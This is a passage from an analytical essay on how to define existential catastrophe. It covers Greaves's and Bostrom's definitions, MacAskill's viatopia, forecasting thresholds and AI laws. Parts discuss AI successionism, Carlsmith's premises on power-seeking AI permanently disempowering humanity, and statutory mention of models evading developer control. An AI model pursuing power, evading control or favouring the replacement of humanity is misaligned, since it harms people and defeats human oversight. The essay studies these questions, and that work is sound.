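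An asteroid that killed everyone comes close to meeting this condition. A space enthusiast, a farmer who loves her village and a monk who hopes his order will last for centuries would each lose nearly everything they hope for. They can agree that the impact would be an existential catastrophe even if they disagree about everything they would do if it missed. Cremer and Kemp concede that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good options, and that most people would probably agree that we should avoid extinction. But the pessimists and defenders of animals whom Greaves mentions may not regard early extinction as bad. Setting their views aside is a value judgement, though a much less controversial one than choosing between the space enthusiast and the farmer.

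Suppose a world government permanently bans human enhancement, allowing changes to human biology only to cure disease. Bostrom thinks such a ban may itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that ordinary human life is worth protecting may think the same about permitting enhancement, if enhanced people would gradually replace everyone else. The reasoning about biodiversity doesn't settle this case, because each side sees a grave loss in what the other wants. Bostrom also suggests that we can treat an outcome as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it *might* be existentially bad. By that standard, both the ban and its absence would be existential risks.

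An open-ended definition may not give a reason to oppose the ban on enhancement. Without the ban, people could choose either kind of life, but that choice might not last. If employers came to prefer enhanced workers, parents who wanted unenhanced children might find that those children could not earn a living. A ban that later generations could repeal would be a compromise. Both sides could accept it while they were unsure of their own views, but not if one side believed that only a permanent ban offered any protection.

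A partial ranking must also account for the size of a loss. On nearly every view, a world that keeps some rare orchid is better than an otherwise identical world that loses it, yet losing the orchid is not an existential catastrophe. The test therefore has to be whether, on nearly every view, *most* of what matters is gone. Fewer events meet this test as we include more views. The permanent plateau no longer qualifies if we include the view of those who admire a fair society without new technology, and painless extinction through childlessness no longer qualifies if we include the strict person-affecting view.

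### Counting options without weighing them

We could try to avoid value judgements by defining existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available to humanity. A LessWrong reader discussing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition said Daniel Dewey had suggested this to him. The reader thought the idea was "kind of doomed". He suspected that an objective count of options would turn into a count of particles, their possible arrangements, or the available energy, and that we would end up measuring something we don't care about.

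Suppose a free society can choose between a thousand ways of life, and also has a beach with 100 pebbles, each of which can lie either side up. The pebbles have 2^100 possible arrangements, so the society has 1,000 × 2^100 options. A dictator then abolishes every way of life but one and adds ten pebbles to the beach. There are now 2^110 options, which is 1,024 × 2^100. If we simply count options, the takeover has slightly increased the number open to humanity.

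To fix this, we could treat all arrangements of the pebbles as one option because the differences between them don't matter, but then we are grouping futures by what matters. People disagree about that, and we can't determine by measurement which grouping to use. Suppose we group futures by biology into those with unenhanced humans, those with enhanced humans and those with software minds. The ban on enhancement then removes two of the three groups. If we instead group futures by whether one person, a few people or everyone governs, the same ban may remove none.

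Grouping futures also doesn't settle how much weight each group should get. Suppose we agree on twenty groups, ten with slavery and ten without. An event that made slavery permanently impossible would remove ten groups, and so would an event that made freedom permanently impossible. If every group has the same weight, the two losses are equal. Weighting the groups by likelihood wouldn't distinguish the two events if slavery and freedom were equally likely. If we also weight the groups by how good they are, we are calculating expected value, which is what Greaves thinks potential amounts to.

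Options can be compared without counting, grouping or weighting them. Humanity has fewer options after an event if every future that is still possible was also possible before it, and some earlier possibilities have gone. This comparison is purely descriptive. By this standard, human extinction reduces humanity's options, but so does permanently abolishing slavery or losing a pebble.

### Futures that fall short without a catastrophe

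In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) doubts that people who kept their options open would usually use them well, so protecting humanity's options may not be enough. He separates "Surviving", the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if it does. He illustrates the difference with figures close to his own views. He supposes that we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that surviving futures are worth, on average, 10 per cent as much as the best feasible future, meaning the one we would get if things went exceptionally well. Removing all the remaining risk would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future's value. Making surviving futures as good as the best feasible one would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is thirty-six times as much.

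An argument by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse helps explain why the figure could be as low as 10 per cent. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with no war and a restored natural world. They argue that even this society could contain a serious flaw that nobody in it noticed. If value grows with scale, the society might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a flourishing civilisation that spanned the galaxy. It might treat conscious software as property, or give such software the vote and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of value as the product of many factors, so that several modest failings can combine into a large loss. A future that scored 80 per cent on each of ten factors would achieve only about 11 per cent of the possible value.

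We can think that humanity will probably miss the best future without knowing what that future is, just as we can expect a random guess at a lock's combination to fail without knowing the combination. But how narrow the target is depends on values. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose may find the common-sense utopia close to perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view that the target is narrow isn't intuitively obvious. If it is right, we should prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

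Their work creates a problem for anyone who leaves "potential" undefined. On a scale where the best future is worth 100, MacAskill's figures give humanity an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 10, so the expected value is now 8. Suppose some event made a common-sense utopia worth 10 permanent and removed all risk of extinction. If potential is the whole range of possible futures, humanity would have lost nearly all of it. If the society was technologically mature, it would be a flawed realization in Bostrom's classification, because it would achieve only a small part of the value it could have had. Yet expected value would have risen from 8 to 10, so by Greaves's formula there would have been no existential catastrophe. We can't decide which answer is right without knowing how much a very happy but limited future is worth, and an open-ended definition was meant to postpone that question.

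Bostrom has offered a reason to think such cases will be rare. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes him as saying that many sufficiently good civilisations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track". If so, we can leave the good future undefined and concentrate on keeping civilisation decent. The paper replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. People in a free society could also reflect sincerely and still be wrong about what is valuable, for example by spending the resources of whole galaxies on temples to the wrong god.

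MacAskill's own proposal, in his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), is to aim for a society that is well placed to find the best futures, which he calls a "viatopia", from the Latin for "by way of". He compares us to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still see that they should climb to higher ground. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take. He thinks any viatopia would need goods that are useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also need to keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time.

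A note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives an exact threshold. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, our society's expected value is 8 per cent of that outcome's, and removing every existential risk would raise it only to 10 per cent. A society could therefore achieve existential security in Ord's sense and still be far from a viatopia. The threshold also reintroduces value judgements, since checking whether a society meets it requires some way of assigning value to its possible futures.

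Another note to the essay suggests that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligent machines could do much of the thinking. But in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026), Stefan Torges argues that machines may help us learn faster but can't hurry the process of "becoming". Faster arguments will not help much if people have to live with an idea for a generation before they can tell whether they want it.

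MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures open, but also to have institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims conflict whenever people want a future that the institutions rule out. One arrangement he mentions is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and none may impose its vision on the others. Monks and space settlers could both live as they wish, but a community that believes it must keep its children from leaving to save their souls would have to give up that belief or break the rules.

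## Defining catastrophe as extinction

People can agree to keep humanity's options open without agreeing on a good future, but they still have to judge which lost options matter. Counting only extinction seems to avoid that judgement, but it requires another about who counts as humanity. People who value space settlement and people who value a fair society disagree about how much we would lose on a permanent plateau, but they can agree about whether everyone is dead. Researchers disagree, however, about whether humanity would be extinct if something else had replaced us, and some people now openly want artificial intelligence to replace us.

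### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves first defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, the simplest definition of this kind. She adds the word "premature" because humanity cannot outlast the universe. Her other changes concern who has to survive and where.

Greaves gives two reasons why losing humanity would be worse than losing another species. Humans have a much greater capacity for well-being than most animals. We are also intelligent enough to have developed the technology behind our large numbers and high living standards, and no other species on Earth has a realistic chance of settling space. These reasons would apply equally to a successor with the same sentience and intelligence, which could be a species that evolved from us, an enhanced posthuman, an artificial intelligence or even a rival species that had mutated. Greaves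 therefore replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

The phrase "on Earth" is also wrong, because an empty Earth would not matter if our descendants were living well on other planets. But the definition still has to mention origins, or the survival of unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy would mean that no extinction had occurred. Greaves is concerned with the absolute amount of value we would lose, not its share of the universe's value. A village that burns down loses just as much if there are a million other villages. She settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

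Each change rests on a view about value, but applying the resulting definition requires only facts, as long as "premature" has a factual test. Whether a being is sentient is presumably a factual question, even if nobody knows how to answer it. Bostrom doesn't need the word "sentient" because he counts a world of unconscious machines as a flawed realization, which is another class of existential catastrophe. An extinction-only definition has no other class, so without "sentient" it would not count such a world as a catastrophe.

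Even so, the wording leaves some cases open. In a note, Greaves says that a takeover by artificial intelligence without feelings need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity dies out, provided that the machines go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Suppose the machines kill everyone and, five centuries later, create ten billion happy and intelligent minds. Intelligent, sentient life of earthly origin has then disappeared and started again, and the definition does not settle whether the gap counts as extinction. Greaves settles it by asking how good the future is, so here she needs a value judgement to interpret a descriptive definition.

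### Whether only *Homo sapiens* counts

Bostrom notes that a new intelligent species might evolve to fill our place during the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable, though this is less likely if the great apes die with us. If the descendants of raccoons were building cities fifty million years from now, Earth-originating intelligent life would, on a literal reading, have survived. Bostrom still counts our extinction as an existential catastrophe, noting that the new species might lack the qualities we value. By "Earth-originating intelligent life" he must therefore mean something like "us and whatever comes from us".

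Cremer and Kemp propose studying the extinction of *Homo sapiens* instead. They regard the fate of posthumans as a separate inquiry and doubt that it belongs under existential risk. *Homo sapiens* exists, so scientists can study it empirically. Researchers can also ask living people, but not posthumans, what they want from the future, which would make preventing extinction a communal project.

Both reasons are about how to do research, and neither shows that the end of our species would always be bad. Over a hundred thousand years, our descendants might change so much that they could no longer have children with people like us, even though nobody died early and each generation was content with its children. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, yet few people would call this a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp can accept that, because they want to study extinction separately from how bad it is.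 But anyone who defines existential catastrophe as "the extinction of *Homo sapiens*" has to count this slow change as one.

### Replacement by artificial intelligence

Artificial successors make it harder to decide whether to define catastrophe as extinction. The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, describes "AI successionism" as a growing movement that sees AI as humanity's rightful successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also finds that such ideas have gained momentum, and notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans.

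Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and one of the movement's advocates, organised an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes his argument that consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible, may be rarer and more precious than anything else that exists, and that humanity carries it as a torch carries a flame. If machines could carry it much further and experience bliss that we cannot imagine, he argues, perhaps we should let them.

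Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 article by Sigal Samuel, reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected at the symposium that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists, and on the podcast she argues that their vision borrows from old religious ideas about salvation. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a 1 May statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

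Other people hope that machines would preserve something of us. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, records the argument that biological humans are too fragile for interstellar travel, but that machines could carry life from Earth and the human legacy into space even if we died out. It also describes a more modest proposal to leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. The table shows whether several such outcomes would count as extinction, depending on who has to survive.

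| What happens | *Homo sapiens* must survive | Earth-originating intelligent life must survive | The survivors must also be sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants slowly become a new species | Extinction | No extinction | No extinction |
| Conscious, intelligent machines replace everyone | Extinction | No extinction | No extinction |
| Intelligent machines without consciousness replace everyone | Extinction | Arguably no extinction | Extinction |
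| Everyone dies, leaving only a capsule of knowledge and DNA | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Machines rule the surviving humans forever | No extinction | No extinction | No extinction |

Faggella's standard is close to the one in Greaves's definition. Replacing us with his successor would not be an extinction in her sense if the successor were conscious and intelligent, but it would be if the successor were not conscious, in which case Faggella would also have lost his reason for wanting the replacement. Carson cannot express his objection in these terms, because under Greaves's wording neither the planned replacement of every human being by conscious machines nor the slow evolution of a new species counts as extinction. If extinction meant the end of *Homo sapiens*, Carson and Faggella could agree that humanity would go extinct and argue about whether that would be good.

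The broader wordings also apply regardless of how the replacement comes about. Suppose conscious machines kill every human and then flourish for a million years. Greaves says only that replacement *need not* be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, and she would presumably regard the killing as appalling. But under an extinction-only definition with her wording, it would not be an existential catastrophe. A government therefore could not use an estimate of existential risk based on that definition to judge how likely AI is to kill its citizens.

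The word "sentient" can also be extremely difficult to apply. In the forum discussion *Alignment and succession*, one commenter gives an example of successionism that does not maximise any one quantity, in which a copy of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's language model, replaces every human. The copies would be intelligent in many respects, but nobody knows whether they would feel anything. Two observers who agreed about what is valuable and about everything they saw in such a world could still disagree about whether intelligent, sentient life had died out.

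Sentience may not be the right test. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a machine without feelings could in principle be a person in one sense used by the philosopher John Rawls, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The paper does not recommend that such machines replace us. But if it is right, a society of them might contain promises, courts and lifelong projects, and Greaves's definition would still treat it as a world in which everyone had died. Ord might not treat it that way, because he would count any new moral agents we create as part of humanity. The facts about the machines are the same on both views, so choosing between "sentient beings" and "moral agents" takes a judgement about what matters.

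Some writers suspect that low opinions of humanity lead people to accept being replaced. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a forum post on how these ideas spread, says stories about human cruelty and irrationality make our replacement seem less tragic. It quotes Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Low opinions of humanity may explain why the view appeals to some people, but they don't show that those people are wrong about what a worthy successor would be.

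### What extinction alone leaves out

The last row of the table shows the main drawback of counting only extinction. Under such a definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe if machines or dictators ruled over miserable people until the end of time. Greaves rejects extinction-only definitions for this reason. One of her examples is a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Another is a world government that uses advanced technology to stay in power permanently, while most people live very badly. She says people who analyse existential risk are at least as concerned about such outcomes as about extinction.

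Leaving out catastrophes other than extinction could distort decisions. Suppose a global surveillance system would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. An agency that counted only extinction would report that the system would halve existential risk.

A permanent collapse might still count indirectly, if it led to premature extinction. The survivors might, for example, be unable to deflect an asteroid that killed them two hundred thousand years later. But the catastrophe would then date from the asteroid impact, long after people had lost most of what they cared about. A collapse that did not bring extinction forward would not count at all.

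Greaves mentions that some people object to calling a dictatorship "existential" when nobody's existence is at stake. She has some sympathy with this objection, but suggests that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. In any case, the objection is only to the name. If we reserved "existential catastrophe" for extinction, we would still want a word for the larger group of outcomes that seem about as bad, and would have to define that word instead.

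### What a descriptive definition would achieve

According to Greaves, the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those in terms of premature extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that a descriptive definition might have advantages, and she considers two reasons why it might.

A descriptive definition might help researchers discuss existential risk in scientific settings that discourage openly evaluative language. Greaves doubts that this requires redefining "existential catastrophe". Researchers could keep an evaluative concept, use it to choose which events to study, and then analyse those events in more neutral language. For instance, they could estimate how likely an AI-supported regime is to become impossible to remove, without using the word "catastrophe" or deciding how bad the regime would be.

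The kind of definition affects whether people with different values argue about how bad an event is or about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. If the definition is "the extinction of *Homo sapiens*", Faggella has to say that some existential catastrophes are welcome. If it is "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", he can say that a worthy successor would prevent one, while Carson says that it would cause one. Greaves finds neither kind of definition clearly better for useful discussion.

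Whether a descriptive or an evaluative definition is better probably depends on its purpose. Forecasters need to agree about which events they are predicting, so a descriptive definition suits them. People setting priorities may prefer an evaluative one, because once they agree that something is an existential catastrophe, they don't also have to argue about whether it would be terrible. They still have to argue about values, but they do so earlier, when deciding whether the event counts as an existential catastrophe.

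Greaves also identifies a trade-off in making definitions more descriptive. Besides requiring the loss to be permanent, an author might require it to be irreversible or to result from badly managed technology. Each condition tells readers more about the cases the author has in mind, but makes the definition more complicated and less widely applicable. A definition restricted to badly managed technology might suit someone who thinks most of the danger this century comes from new inventions, but it would exclude a large asteroid heading for the Earth, even if that were the most urgent threat to humanity.

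### Four subjects instead of one

Cremer and Kemp think the existing definitions combine several subjects that researchers could study separately. They propose four such subjects, and the table applies each to the example of an engineered virus.

| Subject | What it covers | A question about the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad human extinction would be | If the virus killed everyone, would the loss of future generations make that worse? |
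| Existential ethics | The ethics of different forms of society, now and in the distant future | Would constant surveillance of laboratories and homes be an acceptable way to stop it? |
| Catastrophic risks | What contributes to global catastrophes, and how likely they are | How likely is the virus to kill a billion people? |
| Extinction risks | What contributes to human extinction, including smaller catastrophes | How likely is such a pandemic to lead to everyone's death? |

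Cremer and Kemp consider the first two subjects mainly philosophical and the last two better suited to scientific risk analysis. An epidemiologist could then estimate the death toll without a theory of what makes a future good. They say journalists repeatedly mistake Ord's one-in-six estimate for the probability of extinction, and separate figures would also make that mistake harder to make.

They don't claim that the last two subjects would be free of values. They write that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, though researchers can make it more objective by defining terms precisely and stating their assumptions. The subjects also overlap. Researchers who recommend surveillance to stop the virus must consider whether it is proportionate, which is a question for existential ethics.

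The proposal also takes into account events that would not themselves kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp call "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question. They would instead ask how much a process such as climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world. A drought that kills nobody directly might matter a great deal if it made a nuclear war more likely.

Permanent dictatorship is harder to place in this scheme. Existential ethics can address whether such a regime would be terrible, but how likely it is to take power and last is an empirical question. A regime that took power without killing many people would probably not be a global catastrophe under the usual definitions, and it might not make extinction more likely, so researchers would still have to study it under another heading.

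### Dystopias that most theories reject

Cremer and Kemp's suggestion about dystopias could fill this gap. They think it would be easier to specify dystopias that are unacceptable under most theories of value than to agree first on humanity's potential. They mention nuclear winter as a future that almost nobody would want to live in. They also want researchers to distinguish clearly between outcomes that are threatening under a wide range of values and those threatening only under a particular view of our potential.

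Such a list could be useful to forecasters if it described each dystopia in factual terms. One entry might be "for at least a thousand years, most people are legally the property of others and have no realistic means of escape". Forecasters could estimate the probability of that without making value judgements, because those would have been made when the list was written. This would be a descriptive definition of the kind Greaves discusses.

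A definition based on what most theories reject would still require choosing a standard of severity and a way to count theories. Most theories reject a world in which everyone has a permanent toothache, but few people would list it with extinction. A standard of severity means comparing each dystopia with something else, as Greaves does when she uses extinction as a benchmark. The way theories are counted also matters. If hedonism comes in ten varieties and the belief that freedom matters in only three, a simple count would favour hedonism for no good reason.

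A list based on agreement would also leave out some of the most troubling cases. One example is a permanent regime that keeps its subjects comfortable and gives them a drug that makes them happy to obey. A hedonist may find little wrong with the subjects' lives, while someone who values freedom may think they have lost almost everything. The list would omit this regime if too few theories rejected it. Yet a competent dictator might well prefer contented subjects, who would be less likely to rebel.

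### Describing an event before judging it

Another approach is to describe an event and estimate its probability before asking whether it would be an existential catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, does this with the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI. It divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

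| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
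| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives a probability of about 5.4 per cent that AI permanently disempowers humanity in this way. Including the sixth reduces the result to about 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. (In May 2022 he added that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent.) Suppose Priya accepts his first five figures but gives the last premise only 20 per cent, because she thinks the machines would probably create a wonderful future. Her estimate of existential catastrophe is about 1.1 per cent. Setting out the premises separately shows that she and Carlsmith disagree only about the result of losing control, whereas readers who saw only their final figures might think they disagreed about how dangerous the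 technology was.

Carlsmith says he has not thought much about the last premise, but he gives reasons someone might reject it. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent systems come to pursue the same goals because those goals are right. He doubts this, and remarks that a system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. The machines might also be conscious and happy, or share some of our values. These are partly questions of fact, so the last premise does not completely separate values from facts. Priya might give it a low probability because she values machine happiness, or because she expects a lot of it.

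The premise also covers only disempowerment that humans did not intend. Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build, and he allows that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right path. He wants humans to choose that path knowingly rather than have machines force it on them. Faggella could therefore agree that an unintended takeover would very probably be a catastrophe and still hope for a planned succession.

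The method works only if everyone means the same thing by "disempowered". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, and argues that many of the senses involved could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Suppose machines run every government and company but leave people rich, safe and free to live as they like. If that counts as disempowerment, the fifth premise becomes more likely and the sixth less likely. If disempowerment requires that people be dead or captive, the reverse is true.

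*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* itself examines a differently worded claim that many intelligent agents would, if they succeeded, pursue their aims to the point of "existentially catastrophic" disempowerment. Priya cannot accept this claim and then decide separately whether the outcome would be a catastrophe, because "catastrophic" is already part of the claim.

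## Numerical thresholds in research, forecasting and law

A threshold such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years is less open to misunderstanding than "disempowerment", because people can tell whether it has happened by counting the dead. Researchers, forecasters and legislators have written several definitions of this kind, based on deaths, money or the loss of farming and industry. Most of them wanted a name for very large disasters, a question that forecasters could answer, or a point at which an AI company has to take precautions, rather than a definition of existential catastrophe.

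### Deaths, dollars and the loss of farming

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They say an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small to count, while a flu pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if it spared some region completely. They leave the range in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, gives their definition as "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more", which turns the pandemic example into a threshold.

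Global catastrophes in this sense have happened many times. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Humanity recovered from all of them, so the threshold doesn't require permanence. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as a subset and define them without numbers, in terms close to Bostrom's 2002 definition. They say that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than other global catastrophes depends "very sensitively" on how much weight one gives to possible future people. By using numbers, they can define the larger category without settling that question.

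*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is a research agenda on the worst possible effects of climate change. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of 25 per cent of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. It calls a loss of 10 per cent with the same disruption a "global decimation". With eight billion people alive, the two thresholds are 2 billion and 800 million deaths. The first is 200 times the number that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider sufficient for a global catastrophe, so two estimates of "global catastrophic risk" may refer to very different events.

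*Climate Endgame* calls these figures "partly arbitrary". It uses 10 per cent to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25 per cent to mark one that has none, and describes both as rules of thumb. It agrees with *Democratising Risk*, which Kemp co-wrote, that the usual definition of existential risk is too ambiguous, but it doesn't require a democratic discussion of values before research into how a warmer climate could kill billions of people. Kemp (2023) keeps the same terms in a later chapter on ecological crisis.

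A death toll is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Suppose that a pandemic and a nuclear war each kill 90 per cent of humanity. The pandemic leaves buildings, libraries and seed stores intact, so the survivors may rebuild. The war destroys cities and may fill the atmosphere with soot, which would ruin harvests for years, and the survivors may starve.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts futures into four kinds of trajectory: civilisation continues much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, undergoes a radical technological transformation, or spreads beyond Earth. It subdivides catastrophes by whether everyone dies, people survive with farming but no industry, or people survive with neither. Survivors may then recover, stay as they are, or die out in a later disaster.

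This approach reintroduces permanence, but permanence is hard to establish. Farming began in the present warm period between ice ages. Such periods occur roughly every 100,000 years, and Baum and colleagues guess from the last three that perhaps one in three has a climate stable enough for agriculture, though they warn that three cases are too few to rely on. If that guess is right, survivors who failed to restart farming in this warm period might have to wait some 300,000 years for another chance, so a collapse could last longer than our species has existed and still be temporary.

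Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because what to plot depends partly on ethics. Although the outcomes are matters of fact, whether a downward line represents a catastrophe depends on what it measures. Someone who cares about total welfare might plot population size, while someone who cares most about the worst-off might plot inequality. If farm animals count, the total value of life on Earth may already be negative, because people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012 and many of them suffered greatly. On that view, the loss of industrial farming might look like an improvement.

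### Questions that somebody can settle

Forecasters need a condition that somebody can check to determine who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions), estimated the chances of various disasters. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

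The five-year limit is essential because about 60 million people die every year, so more than a tenth of the people alive today will be dead within about fourteen years even if nothing unusual happens. Ordinary deaths cannot meet the condition if the period is short and the question also names a cause, such as nuclear war.

The 5,000 threshold avoids arguments about a few survivors in a bunker, but it also counts some populations that might recover as extinct. Baum and colleagues report estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the smallest human population that could last. They also mention genetic studies, which other researchers dispute, suggesting that our ancestors once numbered only 1,000 to 3,000. If those studies are right, our ancestors would have counted as extinct under the tournament's definition.

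Neither question covers a permanent dictatorship, because nobody could ever check a forecast of one. Someone could check in 2100 whether one party rules every country, but not whether it will rule forever, since it might still fall the next year. The same problem arises with the destruction of humanity's potential. An organiser could ask about a regime that lasts fifty years, but would then have to decide whether fifty years is long enough to stand in for "permanent".

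Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can get a quick and certain answer about next year's missile tests, but it may reveal little about existential risk. An answer about the end of the century matters a great deal but comes too late to be useful. The paper proposes asking a mixture of questions, including some about early-warning signs that experts think are linked to later disasters. It also recommends "reciprocal scoring", in which teams predict each other's forecasts. Organisers can score these predictions within days, and those running the 2022 tournament used the method for every date after 2030. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what other forecasters think, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing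 forecasts with one another.

Any fixed threshold will also exclude some events that the people who set it fear. Karger and colleagues open with a scenario in which a war in the 2030s kills at least 600 million people, about ten times as many as the Second World War. If it killed exactly 600 million out of eight billion people, or 7.5 per cent, the tournament would not have counted it as a catastrophe.

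The choice between the two definitions can reverse the ranking of the dangers. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, beside Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe by about 2120.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ord's existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
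| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | about 17% |

Going by the first column, a government that wanted to prevent mass death would worry almost twice as much about nuclear weapons as about AI. If it wanted to prevent extinction instead, it would go by the second column and worry about five times as much about AI as about nuclear weapons, even though the forecasters and the evidence are the same. Hadshar points out that Ord's figures are not directly comparable, because his definition is strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction and his period is longer. But the gap over AI is so large that Ord and the superforecasters presumably disagree about the facts too.

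Common definitions make such factual disagreements easier to find. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the tournament gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid for good arguments. Both groups were forecasting the same events, so their disagreement can't have been about how good a future without those events would be.

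Estimates can be unreliable even when the event is precisely defined. One reader of the announcement pointed to a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages.

The tournament's vocabulary can also mislead. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who directs the institute's research, says his team split "existential catastrophe" into extinction and the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Events in the second category need not be existential in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. Someone who added permanent dictatorship to the first category and removed recoverable disasters from the second would be forecasting a quite different set of events.

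### Thresholds that trigger legal duties

Legislators have defined risks in terms of both extinction and much smaller disasters. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This has the drawbacks of any extinction-only definition, but the Act also covers global catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. It requires federal officials to assess both kinds of risk over the next thirty years. The assessment would therefore include permanent collapse as a global catastrophic risk.

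California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon or evading its developer's control.

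Fifty casualties is far fewer than 10 million or 2 billion. Such a low threshold makes sense if the law is meant to impose precautions before anything worse happens. But a company's report on "catastrophic risk" in California and a researcher's paper on "global catastrophic risk" may cover almost none of the same events.

New York's RAISE Act shows that the threshold is partly negotiated. The legislature passed it in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments replaced this with a definition close to California's.

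The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a number of deaths. The term means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the products built on these models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, but this threshold measures the size of the model rather than the size of the harm.

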